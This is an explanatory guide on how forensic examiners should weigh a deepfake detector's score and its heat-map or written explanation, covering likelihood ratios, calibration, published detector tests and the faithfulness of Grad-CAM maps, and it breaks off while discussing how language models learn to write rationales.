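# Justified trust in AI-assisted forensic judgements: weighing a detector's explanation against independent evidence

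## What does a detector tell a forensic examiner, and what does its explanation add?

Forensic authentication is the examination of a photograph, video or sound recording to find out whether it is what it purports to be. Examiners have long looked for splices, re-saved files and inconsistent shadows. They now also have to consider deepfakes, which are images, video or speech that generative AI models have produced or altered convincingly enough to give a false impression of who did what. A deepfake detector is a trained model that scores how likely an image, video or recording is to be synthetic or manipulated. Many detectors also provide an explanation, such as a coloured map of the suspicious area or a paragraph of reasons. An examiner who receives both has to decide how much to trust the score and whether the explanation is a reason to trust it more or less.

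### Who authenticates a recording

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body, publishes guidance for forensic laboratories. According to its *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (version 1.2), requests usually concern what kind of camera made the file, whether it is the camera's original, whether someone re-encoded it, and whether anyone altered its content. Under its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025), the examiner starts from two competing propositions, that the image is authentic and that it is not. This guide also separates authenticity from integrity. A hash, a short string that software calculates from a file's contents, can show that two copies are identical, but not that the scene took place. Examining the file can't rule out a staged event either, since a camera-original video may show people acting from a script.

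Investigators collect the recording and document where it came from and who handled it. Police1's *The liar's dividend*, an article for police officers, now treats this work as a core duty. The forensic examiner tests the file. In a jury trial, the judge then decides whether the jury may see the recording, and the jury decides what to make of it.

These roles are easy to confuse. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (2026), a child-protection case, a family court accepted an FBI agent's testimony as showing that three videos had no signs of tampering. Chief Judge Wilson, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, observed that the agent knew this field of crime well, but that nobody had established that the agent was trained to spot altered video. Nobody had asked whether the agent used a forensic tool. The majority held that the family court should not have admitted the videos, but added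 that failure to authenticate a video does not mean it is false.

### An invented case

Suppose prosecutors in an assault trial offer a phone video in which the defendant shouts a threat and strikes the complainant. The phone is missing, so the police hold only a copy of the file. The defence says the video is synthetic. A forensic examiner runs the copy through a detector, which returns a score of 0.91 and the label "fake". It also returns a paragraph about blurred teeth and a heat map that is brightest over the defendant's mouth.

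Commercial tools already return explanations with their verdicts. Biometric Update's *Startup launches deepfake detection capable of tracing images to specific tools* describes a product from the Canadian company Winston AI that gives a verdict, a confidence score, a region-by-region breakdown and a written summary. The company offers it for legal evidence review, among other uses. A rival product from the Dutch firm Cyberette adds heat maps and timecodes. Cyberette's chief executive, Julia Jakimenko, says in Biometric Update's *Cyberette launches deepfake forensics platform to show where media was manipulated* that a real-or-fake score is the start of the work.

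Appeal courts have already heard similar cases that did not involve a detector. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on October 9, 2026. Police never recovered the device that had recorded a sexual assault. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the trial court admitted the video on that testimony. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording, and the conviction stood. In the invented case, the detector's score of 0.91 looks like the evidence that was lacking in Iowa, so its weight as evidence matters. If the score is wrong, the jury may disregard a genuine recording of an assault. A low score for a fabricated video could help to convict an innocent person.

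The missing phone makes the examiner's work harder, because SWGDE recommends comparing a questioned file with a sample from the same device where possible. In Heute's *Experten warnen*, Austrian court experts Georg Jeitler and Karsten Theiner urge investigators to secure original files and devices early and keep them until trial.

### From a recording to a score

Detection, as Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe it, is an attempt to establish whether the statistical patterns in a signal fit natural capture or synthetic generation better. Developers do not usually write those patterns down. They collect a large number of recordings of known origin, label each one 1 for fake or 0 for genuine, and set some aside for testing. For video, software typically cuts the face out of a sample of frames and feeds the pixel values into a neural network,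 a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the end of the chain stands a single number, *z*, which a standard function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A *z* of 2.31 gives a score *s* of 0.91. During training, the software compares each score with the true label and computes a penalty, commonly −ln(*s*) for a fake and −ln(1 − *s*) for a genuine item. The penalty for a score of 0.91 is therefore 0.09 if the clip is fake and 2.41 if it is genuine. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. To score a whole video, a tool may average the scores of its frames.

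Nothing in this procedure steers the network towards teeth, or even towards traces of forgery. The network can lower the penalty by using any difference between the fake and genuine examples, even compression settings that happened to go with one set of clips. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of explainable deepfake detection, gives this as one reason for wanting explanations. They might show whether a detector relies on general traces of manipulation, such as the blending boundary around a swapped face, or on the quirks of one generator.

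Somebody chooses a threshold, and the tool labels every item that scores above it "fake". Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the tool labels fake, and specificity is the share of genuine items that it labels genuine. With a higher threshold, the tool mislabels fewer genuine items but misses more fakes, so neither figure means much without the other.

Suppose that a laboratory tests the detector on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine phone clips with a threshold of 0.5, and that 900 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine clips score above it. Sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95%, though real error rates vary widely with the material. Overall accuracy is 92.5%, but accuracy gives equal weight to missing a fake and flagging a genuine clip as fake. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that the real-world risks of the two mistakes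 can differ.

### What 0.91 is worth as evidence

A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the video is fake only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 91% of the items with that score are fake, and only where fakes are about as common as they were in the test. Most people would read the score as that probability anyway. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes newsrooms and content platforms doing much the same, treating a detector's output as a degree of trust, while researchers overwhelmingly report accuracy.

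Forensic scientists prefer to state the value of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the item is fake than if it is genuine.

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{fake})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

A ratio above 1 supports "fake", a ratio below 1 supports "genuine", and a ratio of 1 supports neither. If the finding is only the label "fake", the ratio from the laboratory's numbers is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. But the examiner also knows the score. Suppose that most of the fakes scored above 0.98, and that only 40 fakes and 8 genuine clips scored between 0.90 and 0.92. For a score near 0.91, the ratio is then 0.040 / 0.008 = 5, which is much weaker support than the label alone suggested. The detector is also overconfident in this range, since its scores are at least 0.90 but only 40 of the 48 clips (83%) are fake.

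Even a sound likelihood ratio gives the probability that the video is fake only when combined with the prior odds. These are the odds before anyone considers the finding, and they depend on the rest of the case. The ratio multiplies the prior odds, so if those are 1 to 10, a ratio of 5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one third. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) separates the examiner's task of supplying the ratio from the decision, which also depends on the prior odds and the consequences of errors. The paper also warns against converting the score into odds and calling the result a likelihood ratio. Here that would give 0.91 / 0.09, or about 10, twice the value that the test clips support.

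### The kinds of explanation

Software usually draws a heat map after the detector has produced its score. One method covers small patches of the frame in turn and records how far the score falls each time; another works backwards through the network's arithmetic to estimate how much each region contributed. Both show the examiner which regions affected the score, but not why. The bright patch on the defendant's mouth fits a lip-sync fake, which, as Gazis and colleagues explain, mainly alters the mouth region to match new audio. It could also come from a genuine phone video of someone shouting, because the mouth moves a lot and is blurred by motion and compression.

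A written rationale explains in ordinary language why the detector judged the item real or fake. Some tools pass the frame and the verdict to a separate language model, which writes a rationale to fit the verdict. Because this rationale is written after the decision, it cannot have influenced it. In other tools, a single multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, generates both the reasons and the verdict, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. *Look Before You Judge* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model proposes suspicious regions, processes each of them, and then gives a verdict on the whole image. In tests with five openly available models and two benchmarks, this improved detection accuracy and tied the explanations more closely to the image.

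Measured artefacts are different because someone can compute them again. Tiny manufacturing differences between the pixels of a camera sensor leave a stable noise pattern in its pictures, known as photo-response non-uniformity. An examiner can estimate this pattern from several pictures taken with the same phone and calculate how well it correlates with a questioned image. Such measurements are part of a detector's decision if it computes its score from them. The speech detector in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection* works similarly, using separate sub-models for different artefacts, each with its own calibrated score. If an examiner takes the measurement with another tool, it is a second test of the recording and does not explain the detector's result.

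Finally, a tool may show similar examples. In a prototype network, the detector compares the new item with typical cases stored during training and uses the similarities to compute its score. A tool can also search a database for lookalikes after the score has been computed. The two displays could look the same on screen, so the examiner has to check the documentation to see which one the tool provides.

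### Trust and reliance

Relying on a detector is an act, distinct from the attitude of trust. An examiner may trust a detector but set its output aside, or doubt it but follow it because a hearing is close. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives a medical example of reliance, in which a physician accepts an AI system's predictions.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust in a model as believing that it can keep to a contract, meaning a stated expectation of what it will do, and accepting the risk that it will not. The contract has to be explicit because an examiner can reasonably trust a detector on clean studio footage but distrust it on a clip that has passed through a messaging app.

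Jacovi and colleagues consider trust in a model warranted only if the model's real capability causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the user's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If somebody replaced the examiner's detector with a coin flip but kept the heat maps and fluent paragraphs, and the examiner's confidence stayed the same, then the presentation had been producing that confidence. Justified trust would have changed with the detector's reliability. (Jacovi and colleagues call this "warranted" trust, and keep "justified" for trust between people that nobody betrayed and "reliance" for things like stools.) A correct answer doesn't show that trust was justified, because people can trust a capable detector for bad reasons.

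Warranted trust in a model can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's record in tests that resemble its real use, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning process and find that it matches what they already regard as sound. Explanations matter mainly for intrinsic trust.

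An explanation can help an examiner judge when to rely on a detector's output. Jacovi and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that is right only half the time, with an explanation that shows which kinds of input it tends to get right. The explanation does not make the model more accurate, but it helps the user anticipate which outputs to accept. An explanation like this for the assault video, which scored 0.91, would help the examiner judge whether the video resembles the 40 fakes that scored near that value or the 8 genuine clips that did. If a tool produces a paragraph about mouths whenever the score passes 0.9, the paragraph gives the examiner no information beyond the score.

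### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether an explanation can support intrinsic trust depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and which applies equally to detectors. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually drove the output, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations that aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that an offender will reoffend for the model's reasoning.

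An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, which makes its unfaithfulness harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. Better human performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, and neither does a person's impression that it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable should be tested.

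In the assault case, the examiner can look at the frames and confirm that the teeth are blurred. This shows that the explanation describes the video correctly, and probably makes it more persuasive, but it does not show that the blur produced the score of 0.91, which might have come from compression noise in the background. If further tests showed that the blur did drive the score, the explanation would be faithful, but the detector could still be wrong, because ordinary phone footage also blurs teeth. The examiner would then have a reason to discount the score. Such tests are all indirect, since nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available methods rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions from one task or model to another, and it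 treats measuring faithfulness as a problem that is still open. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for a certain kind of input.

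## How far can a detector's score be trusted before any explanation is read?

Extrinsic trust in a detector depends on its record in tests that resemble the case, which an examiner can check before reading the detector's explanation. In the tests published in 2026, error rates vary widely between tools, between generators (the AI models that make the fakes) and between clean and poor footage. A detector's overall accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how it will perform on a single exhibit.

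### Six public tools

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested six free tools on 250 still images. Two investigators with experience of image analysis for law enforcement ran the tests. Three of the tools (Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify) display measurements such as error level analysis, which re-saves an image and maps how much each region changes, and the investigator decides whether the result points to a fake. The investigators ran 63 fake and 37 genuine images through these tools. The other three (FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI) are detectors that return a label and a confidence score. The investigators ran 90 fake and 60 genuine images through the detectors, and one investigator also judged this second set by eye.

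| Tool | Fakes missed | Genuine images called fake | Likelihood ratio of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 17% | 30% | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics | 16% | 43% | 1.9 |
| InVID & WeVerify | 13% | 62% | 1.4 |
| FaceOnLive | 30% | 8% | 8.4 |
| Bitmind | 48% | 8% | 6.3 |
| DecopyAI | 52% | 7% | 7.2 |
| Investigator, by eye | 6% | 7% | 14 |

The last column is calculated from the number of images in each group. With InVID & WeVerify, the investigator called 23 of the 37 genuine images fake, so a finding of "fake" made this way provides almost no evidence. In one genuine photograph, a strongly coloured object against a contrasting background triggered several of the tool's measurements at once. Forensically's search for copied regions produced false matches in the repeating textures of a building. Some of the genuine images in this set had ordinary edits, so the comparison with the detectors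 is not quite fair.

The detectors rarely flagged genuine images, but they missed between 30% and 52% of the fakes, and which ones they missed depended on the generator. DecopyAI caught all ten images from StyleGAN3 but only one of the ten from StarGAN2. All three detectors missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. With a sample this small, a tool that catches a quarter of HeyGen's output would still miss all ten about once in 18 attempts. Even so, if the suspected source is HeyGen, the label "genuine" from these tools has no value, because they gave it to all of the HeyGen fakes and to about 92% of the genuine images. Rettinger and colleagues also found that the confidence score could stay high when a detector missed a fake, so users could not rely on it to spot the error.

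### What the human eye can still do

The investigator judged the 150 images by eye before using the detectors, without knowing which were fake and with no aid except zoom. They got 141 right (94%) and were usually right when a detector disagreed. But this is one professional's score, and many of the fakes came from older generators, such as SimSwap (2020) and StyleGAN3 (2021), so it does not measure how well investigators can spot today's fakes.

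A later test, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), suggests how far the figure could fall. It used fake clips of people speaking in public, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 student volunteers watched five-second clips without sound. They caught 52.6% of the fakes and called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so their verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. For one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a real first frame, they caught 25% of the fakes, which is about how often they called genuine footage fake, so they could not tell the two apart. The students saw only short, silent clips, whereas forensic examiners have time and can zoom in, and nobody has retested the investigator's 94% on these generators.

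A generator's age is only a rough guide to how hard its fakes are to detect. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to judge still faces from five generators. Before any training, participants judging single images were right 57% to 58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, and 75% to 82% when they came from GPT-5. The newer images tended to look too polished, while StyleGAN2 left small local flaws that untrained people overlooked. Training did not always help, and a general course on artefacts lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% on single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, another recent generator.

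Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley who has spent years authenticating material for governments and journalists, described a loss of this kind in 2026. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times, "I feel like I'm going blind," and that he had begun to fail tests he had designed himself. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, dates the change to the preceding six months, and Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) adds that fakes now evade tools he created. Yet Farid told a Berkeley class that he remained confident in full investigations, which take time. His remarks are one expert's account, but they fit the *DF26* results. They concern judging by eye, which is only a small part of a forensic examination.

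### Detectors on ordinary phone footage

The disputed assault video is a phone recording, and phone recordings are hard for detectors to classify. In early 2025 a US judge sent a team at Northwestern University a real video of the judge chopping wood and asked them to make a deepfake from it. The team swapped in the faces of two consenting people, and AI detectors could not classify the results correctly. The camera moved and zoomed, the face was often small, and the swing of the axe sometimes hid part of it.

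In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) ran a controlled comparison of people and deepfake detectors. They trained 32 detector designs separately on three collections of fakes, which produced 95 usable detectors, and recruited 200 people to rate 60 videos each. On DF40, a standard benchmark of well-lit faces from YouTube, people averaged 74% accuracy and detectors 61%. On a new set of face swaps made from phone videos of people doing everyday things at home, people averaged 78% and detectors 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors' accuracy on the phone videos had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, so few detectors did much better than the average.

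Running several detectors on the same clip helped little. Combining all the detectors, with more weight on the accurate ones, raised accuracy on the phone videos only to 61%, while combining the human ratings raised it to 93%. The detectors evidently shared a weakness. The combined detectors also made seven very confident errors that the combined human raters avoided, and in all seven they labelled a genuine phone video as fake. In the test of public tools, by contrast, the three detectors mostly erred by labelling fakes as genuine. An examiner therefore cannot assume that detectors in general err in one direction.

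Detectors can still outperform people on some material. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that detectors identified deepfake faces in still pictures with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. On video, the detectors fell to chance and people were right about two-thirds of the time. Postiglione and colleagues used face-swap videos made with public tools, so their results for people may not apply to scenes generated from scratch.

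### Calibration error

A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if its scores show when it is likely to be wrong. On the phone videos, the 95 detectors were almost as confident when they were wrong (0.798 on average) as when they were right (0.815). People were less confident when they were wrong (0.77 on average) than when they were right (0.90).

Researchers usually measure how far scores depart from real frequencies with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the test items into bins by score, take the difference in each bin between the average score and the share of items that are fake, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

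$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,f_b - \bar{s}_b\,\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of items in bin *b*, *N* the total, *f<sub>b</sub>* the share of fakes in the bin and *s̄<sub>b</sub>* the average score. In the invented laboratory test, 48 of the 2,000 clips scored between 0.90 and 0.92, and 83% of them were fake, about 0.08 below the average score. This bin is so small that the difference adds only 0.002 to the ECE. The ECE can therefore be low even when there is a substantial error at the one score that matters in a case, so an examiner should ask for the figures near that score.

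Published calibration errors also need checking. Postiglione and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10 for the detectors on phone videos. Their ECE compares confidence in the chosen label with accuracy, rather than the score with the share of fakes. The reported value is hard to reconcile with their other results. The detectors were right 54% of the time with an average confidence of about 81%, and an ECE calculated this way cannot be smaller than the difference between those two figures, about 0.27.

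### Why calibration fails on unfamiliar fakes

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Md Anas Biswas finds that a detector's raw scores become less reliable as its ability to tell fakes from genuine items falls. Biswas ran three detectors on fakes from 20 or 21 generators each, 61 combinations in all, and measured the detector's ability in each combination by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. As AUC fell, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw scores rose almost in a straight line, from 0.02 in the best combinations to 0.58 in the worst. The correlations between AUC and ECE for the three detectors were −0.98, −0.98 and −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

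Image quality might have caused both problems, so Biswas also took fakes that one detector handled fairly well and scored them with a version of the same network trained on another type of forgery. This version was much worse at detecting fakes and had a higher calibration error on the same images.

A calibrator is a formula that converts raw scores into probabilities, and somebody has to fit it to examples of known origin. Biswas tried this in two ways. The first was to fit a new calibrator for each generator, using labelled examples from that generator. The second was to fit one calibrator on six familiar face-swap generators and apply it unchanged to all the others, as a laboratory would have to do with a fake of unknown origin. Four generators show the pattern for the main detector, which had learned from face swaps:

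| Generator | AUC | ECE, raw score | ECE, calibrator fitted to this generator | ECE, calibrator carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| DDIM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DiT | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| PixArt | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

About 100 labelled frames were enough to bring the typical expected calibration error (ECE) down to between 0.03 and 0.05, however poor the detector. Without labelled examples, the carried-over calibrator failed where the detector was weak. Its average ECE was 0.033 on generators where the detector's AUC was above 0.85, and 0.451 where it was below 0.60.

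Calibration makes a weak detector's scores reflect how weak it is, but does not make it better at telling fake frames from genuine ones. In this collection, 83% of the test frames were fake, so a detector that could not tell them apart would be well calibrated if it gave every frame a score of 0.83. That score would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and be useless as evidence. It would also be wrong anywhere with a different share of fakes. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, and the share among disputed court exhibits may be different again.

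The main detector's average score also fell almost in step with its ability to detect fakes, which means that it tended to give low scores to the fakes it did not recognise. An examiner would therefore see a reassuring score in the cases where the detector performed worst. Heat maps are unlikely to warn the examiner, because Biswas found that they became less faithful on the same generators.

The carried-over calibrator was usually unreliable on a generator when the scores for a batch of that generator's frames were on average closer to the undecided middle. Checking for this requires no labels. A platform that receives thousands of files from one source can do it, but an examiner with a single disputed clip has no comparable batch.

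Biswas tested the carried-over calibrator on only one detector, and the generators date from 2024 or earlier. An earlier version of the paper also reported that even labelled examples could not repair a weak detector. Biswas withdrew that result after tracing it to a common way of computing ECE that mishandles tied scores. The link between raw error and ability does not depend on that fault, and it held when Biswas repeated the analysis with equal numbers of fake and genuine frames.

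The *DF26* results suggest that newer generators cause the same problem. Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detectors, all trained on a collection of fakes from 2019, and found AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. One that had reached 0.94 on another benchmark fell to 0.50. They retrained the best of the nine on clips from a single newer generator. Its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1, which was not in its training data, rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but on Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a different generator lowered its average AUC. New training data can help a great deal, but nobody can yet predict which fakes it will help with.

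### NIST's evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing an evaluation that addresses this problem. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a plan in which developers train detectors on older fakes and evaluators test them on both older and newer ones, including images with added blur or compression. NIST also intends to publish guidelines that call for testing detectors on low-quality surveillance footage and files that have passed through social media, and for retesting them regularly against new generators and after every software update. Examiners will learn to run such tests themselves with a "Challenge Kit" of sample data and scoring software.

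NIST's *GenAI* page describes a second project, which starts with entirely synthetic faces and uses them in face swaps, body swaps and changes of context. The organisers also alter images to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to people. NIST justifies the work by citing a 45% to 50% drop in detector performance between academic tests and operational use. Neither its account of this project nor its account of the first, updated in August 2026, includes results for any detector.

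Even once results are available, they may not be enough for casework. The *Guardians* programme relies on AUC and the ROC curve, which describe how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items across all possible thresholds. If a developer halved all of a detector's scores, its AUC would stay the same, but a score of 0.91 would become 0.455. An examiner also needs to know the error rates at the threshold in use and how often items with scores close to the one in the case are fake.

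### Questions about the 0.91

In the assault case, the label "fake" had a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in the laboratory's test. But the police's copy of the video may have passed through a messaging app, so the examiner should ask how often the detector flags genuine phone clips after the same compression. If the laboratory sends its genuine clips through the app and the detector flags 30% of them instead of 5%, the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, even if the detector still catches 90% of the fakes.

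The examiner should also ask which generators the test covered. If the detector caught only 40% of the fakes from a newer generator, the ratio for "fake" would fall from 18 to 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, which is still some support. A "genuine" label would weaken more. In the original test, that label was 9.5 times as probable for a genuine clip as for a fake, but with the newer generator the ratio would fall to 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The examiner needs to check both footage quality and generator coverage whatever the score, although poor footage weakens a high score most and an unfamiliar generator weakens a low score most.

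A recent test report can cover old generators. Rettinger and colleagues published in March 2026 but used several generators that were more than four years old. The examiner needs to know when the generators were released and which version of the detector was tested, since an update can change the detector's scores. If the supplier cannot provide these details, the laboratory can film genuine clips on the same model of phone, make fakes with several current generators, run all the clips through the app and count how many of each kind score near 0.91. Until somebody has done this, the examiner cannot report a sound likelihood ratio for the score.

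## Does the explanation report what the detector actually did?

Suppose the laboratory has finished its tests and knows how reliable a score near 0.91 is on phone footage like the assault video. The examiner then considers the heat map, which is brightest over the defendant's mouth, and the paragraph about blurred teeth. Both can support intrinsic trust only if they are faithful, meaning that the mouth and the teeth actually raised the score. Researchers have tested faithfulness more directly for heat maps than for written rationales, and both kinds of explanation get worse on the fakes that are hardest for detectors to identify.

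### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Many heat maps come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method that Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. By this stage, a face crop of 256 by 256 pixels may have shrunk to an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell stands for a block 32 pixels wide.

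The software first runs the frame through the detector and keeps the feature maps *A*<sup>1</sup>, *A*<sup>2</sup> and so on, together with *z*, the number that the detector squeezes into a score. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find the gradient for each cell, which is how fast *z* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over all *N* cells of feature map *k* becomes that map's weight:

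$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of the pattern would raise the score. Finally, the software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

It stretches the grid *M* to the size of the frame and colours it.

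Suppose a detector has only two feature maps, with weights 0.8 and −0.5. Over the defendant's mouth, their values are 3 and 1, which gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9 and appears as a bright patch on the heat map. Over the wall behind, their values are 1 and 4, which gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.2, and the software replaces this with zero. The wall pulled the score towards "genuine", but on the heat map it is as dark as a region with no influence. An examiner who sees only the map therefore can't tell which regions pulled the score towards "genuine".

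The colours can mislead too. Display software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, so a frame that scored 0.10 may have a patch as red as one in a frame that scored 0.99. The weights are also averaged over the whole frame and based on the effect of very small changes. A Grad-CAM map is therefore an estimate of which regions mattered, and it needs to be checked.

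### Removing a region and watching the score

The most direct check is to cover the highlighted region and run the detector again. If the score of 0.91 falls to 0.40 when the examiner covers the highlighted mouth, but only to 0.89 when the examiner covers an equal area of wall, the map highlighted a region that affected the score. Researchers often automate this by removing pixels from the most highlighted to the least and plotting the score, which should fall early if the map is faithful.

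In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of its output should change. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from properly trained ones. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same map in every case because they mainly traced the edges of objects, yet people had found those maps convincing. Grad-CAM passed both checks, but a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong region.

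Gowrisankar and Thing (2024) argued that removal tests, developed for object classifiers, are poorly suited to deepfake detectors. Covering the dog in a photograph should lower an object classifier's score for "dog". But a deepfake detector has learned to respond to signs of alteration, and a grey square over the mouth is itself an alteration. The score may rise because of the square, or fall because a face with a square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so neither change isolates the effect of the mouth. Gowrisankar and Thing instead proposed an adversarial test that makes small pixel changes, computed to push the detector towards the wrong answer, in the regions that the explanation marks as important. This avoids the conspicuous square, but a detector may be easy to fool in a region that did not produce its original score.

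### Heat maps are least faithful on the hardest fakes

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas kept the removal test but changed how its result is measured. The usual version penalises good detectors because they give obvious fakes a score close to 1, where the squeezing function is almost flat. Lowering *z* from 6.9 to 4.6 reduces the score only from 0.999 to 0.99, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0 reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.5. Removing a patch can therefore change *z* a lot but barely change the score. When Biswas first measured absolute falls in the score, the generators ranked in the opposite order to every other measure.

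Biswas then used the software to divide each image into 64 patches and record each patch's importance on the Grad-CAM map and the change in the score when only that patch was missing. Faithfulness was the Spearman correlation between these two sets of numbers, which is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Across 20 generators, the map's faithfulness rose with the detector's ability to tell a generator's fakes from genuine images (correlation +0.94). On fakes from SimSwap and BlendFace, where the detector's AUC was about 0.95, the patches that the map emphasised tended to move the score more. On fakes from PixArt and Wav2Lip, where the AUC was below 0.5, a patch's importance on the map was unrelated to its effect on the score. A bright patch on the defendant's mouth would suggest a lip-sync fake, which is the kind Wav2Lip makes. On such fakes,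 this detector could have produced a bright patch anywhere, and the examiner could have learned nothing about the score from its position.

The +0.94 describes how the generators rank against each other. It does not mean that the maps for familiar fakes are 94% faithful, and it cannot be applied to a single image. Covering one patch at a time may also miss a trace spread over the whole frame, such as compression noise, because the other 63 patches still contain it. Biswas could test only the two convolutional detectors because Grad-CAM cannot draw a map from the third, a transformer. Biswas also did not run Adebayo's randomisation check. Gowrisankar and Thing's objection still applies to the patches, although comparing ranks helps if covering each patch disturbs the detector by about the same amount.

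An examiner can repeat the patch test on a disputed clip, because the test does not require knowing whether the clip is fake. If the map and the measured effects disagree, the examiner should disregard the map. If they agree, the map is a fair guide to what affected the score, though the detector may still be wrong.

### How a language model learns to write reasons

Written rationales come from multimodal language models, which convert a picture into a sequence of numbers and then produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers usually start by showing such a model many images, each with a reference answer that contains a verdict and reasons. For every word *w<sub>t</sub>* of the reference answer, the software computes a penalty that is large if the model gave that word a low probability, and then adds up the penalties:

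$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln P(w_t \mid \text{image}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Training lowers this total. In a 100-word answer the verdict may be a single word, so most of the penalty depends on how closely the model imitates the reference's wording, and none of it depends on whether the reasons influenced the verdict.

The reference answers often come from other AI models. In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) built a collection of a million images with 1.53 million explanations in this way. To explain a fake, a language model received the edited picture, the original, the instruction for the edit and a list of visible differences, so it would almost certainly mention the right object. A detector trained on these texts gets only the edited picture but has to write as if it had seen the rest. It may learn to notice the altered object, but it may also learn which phrases usually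 occur in explanations of fakes, and either would lower the penalty during training.

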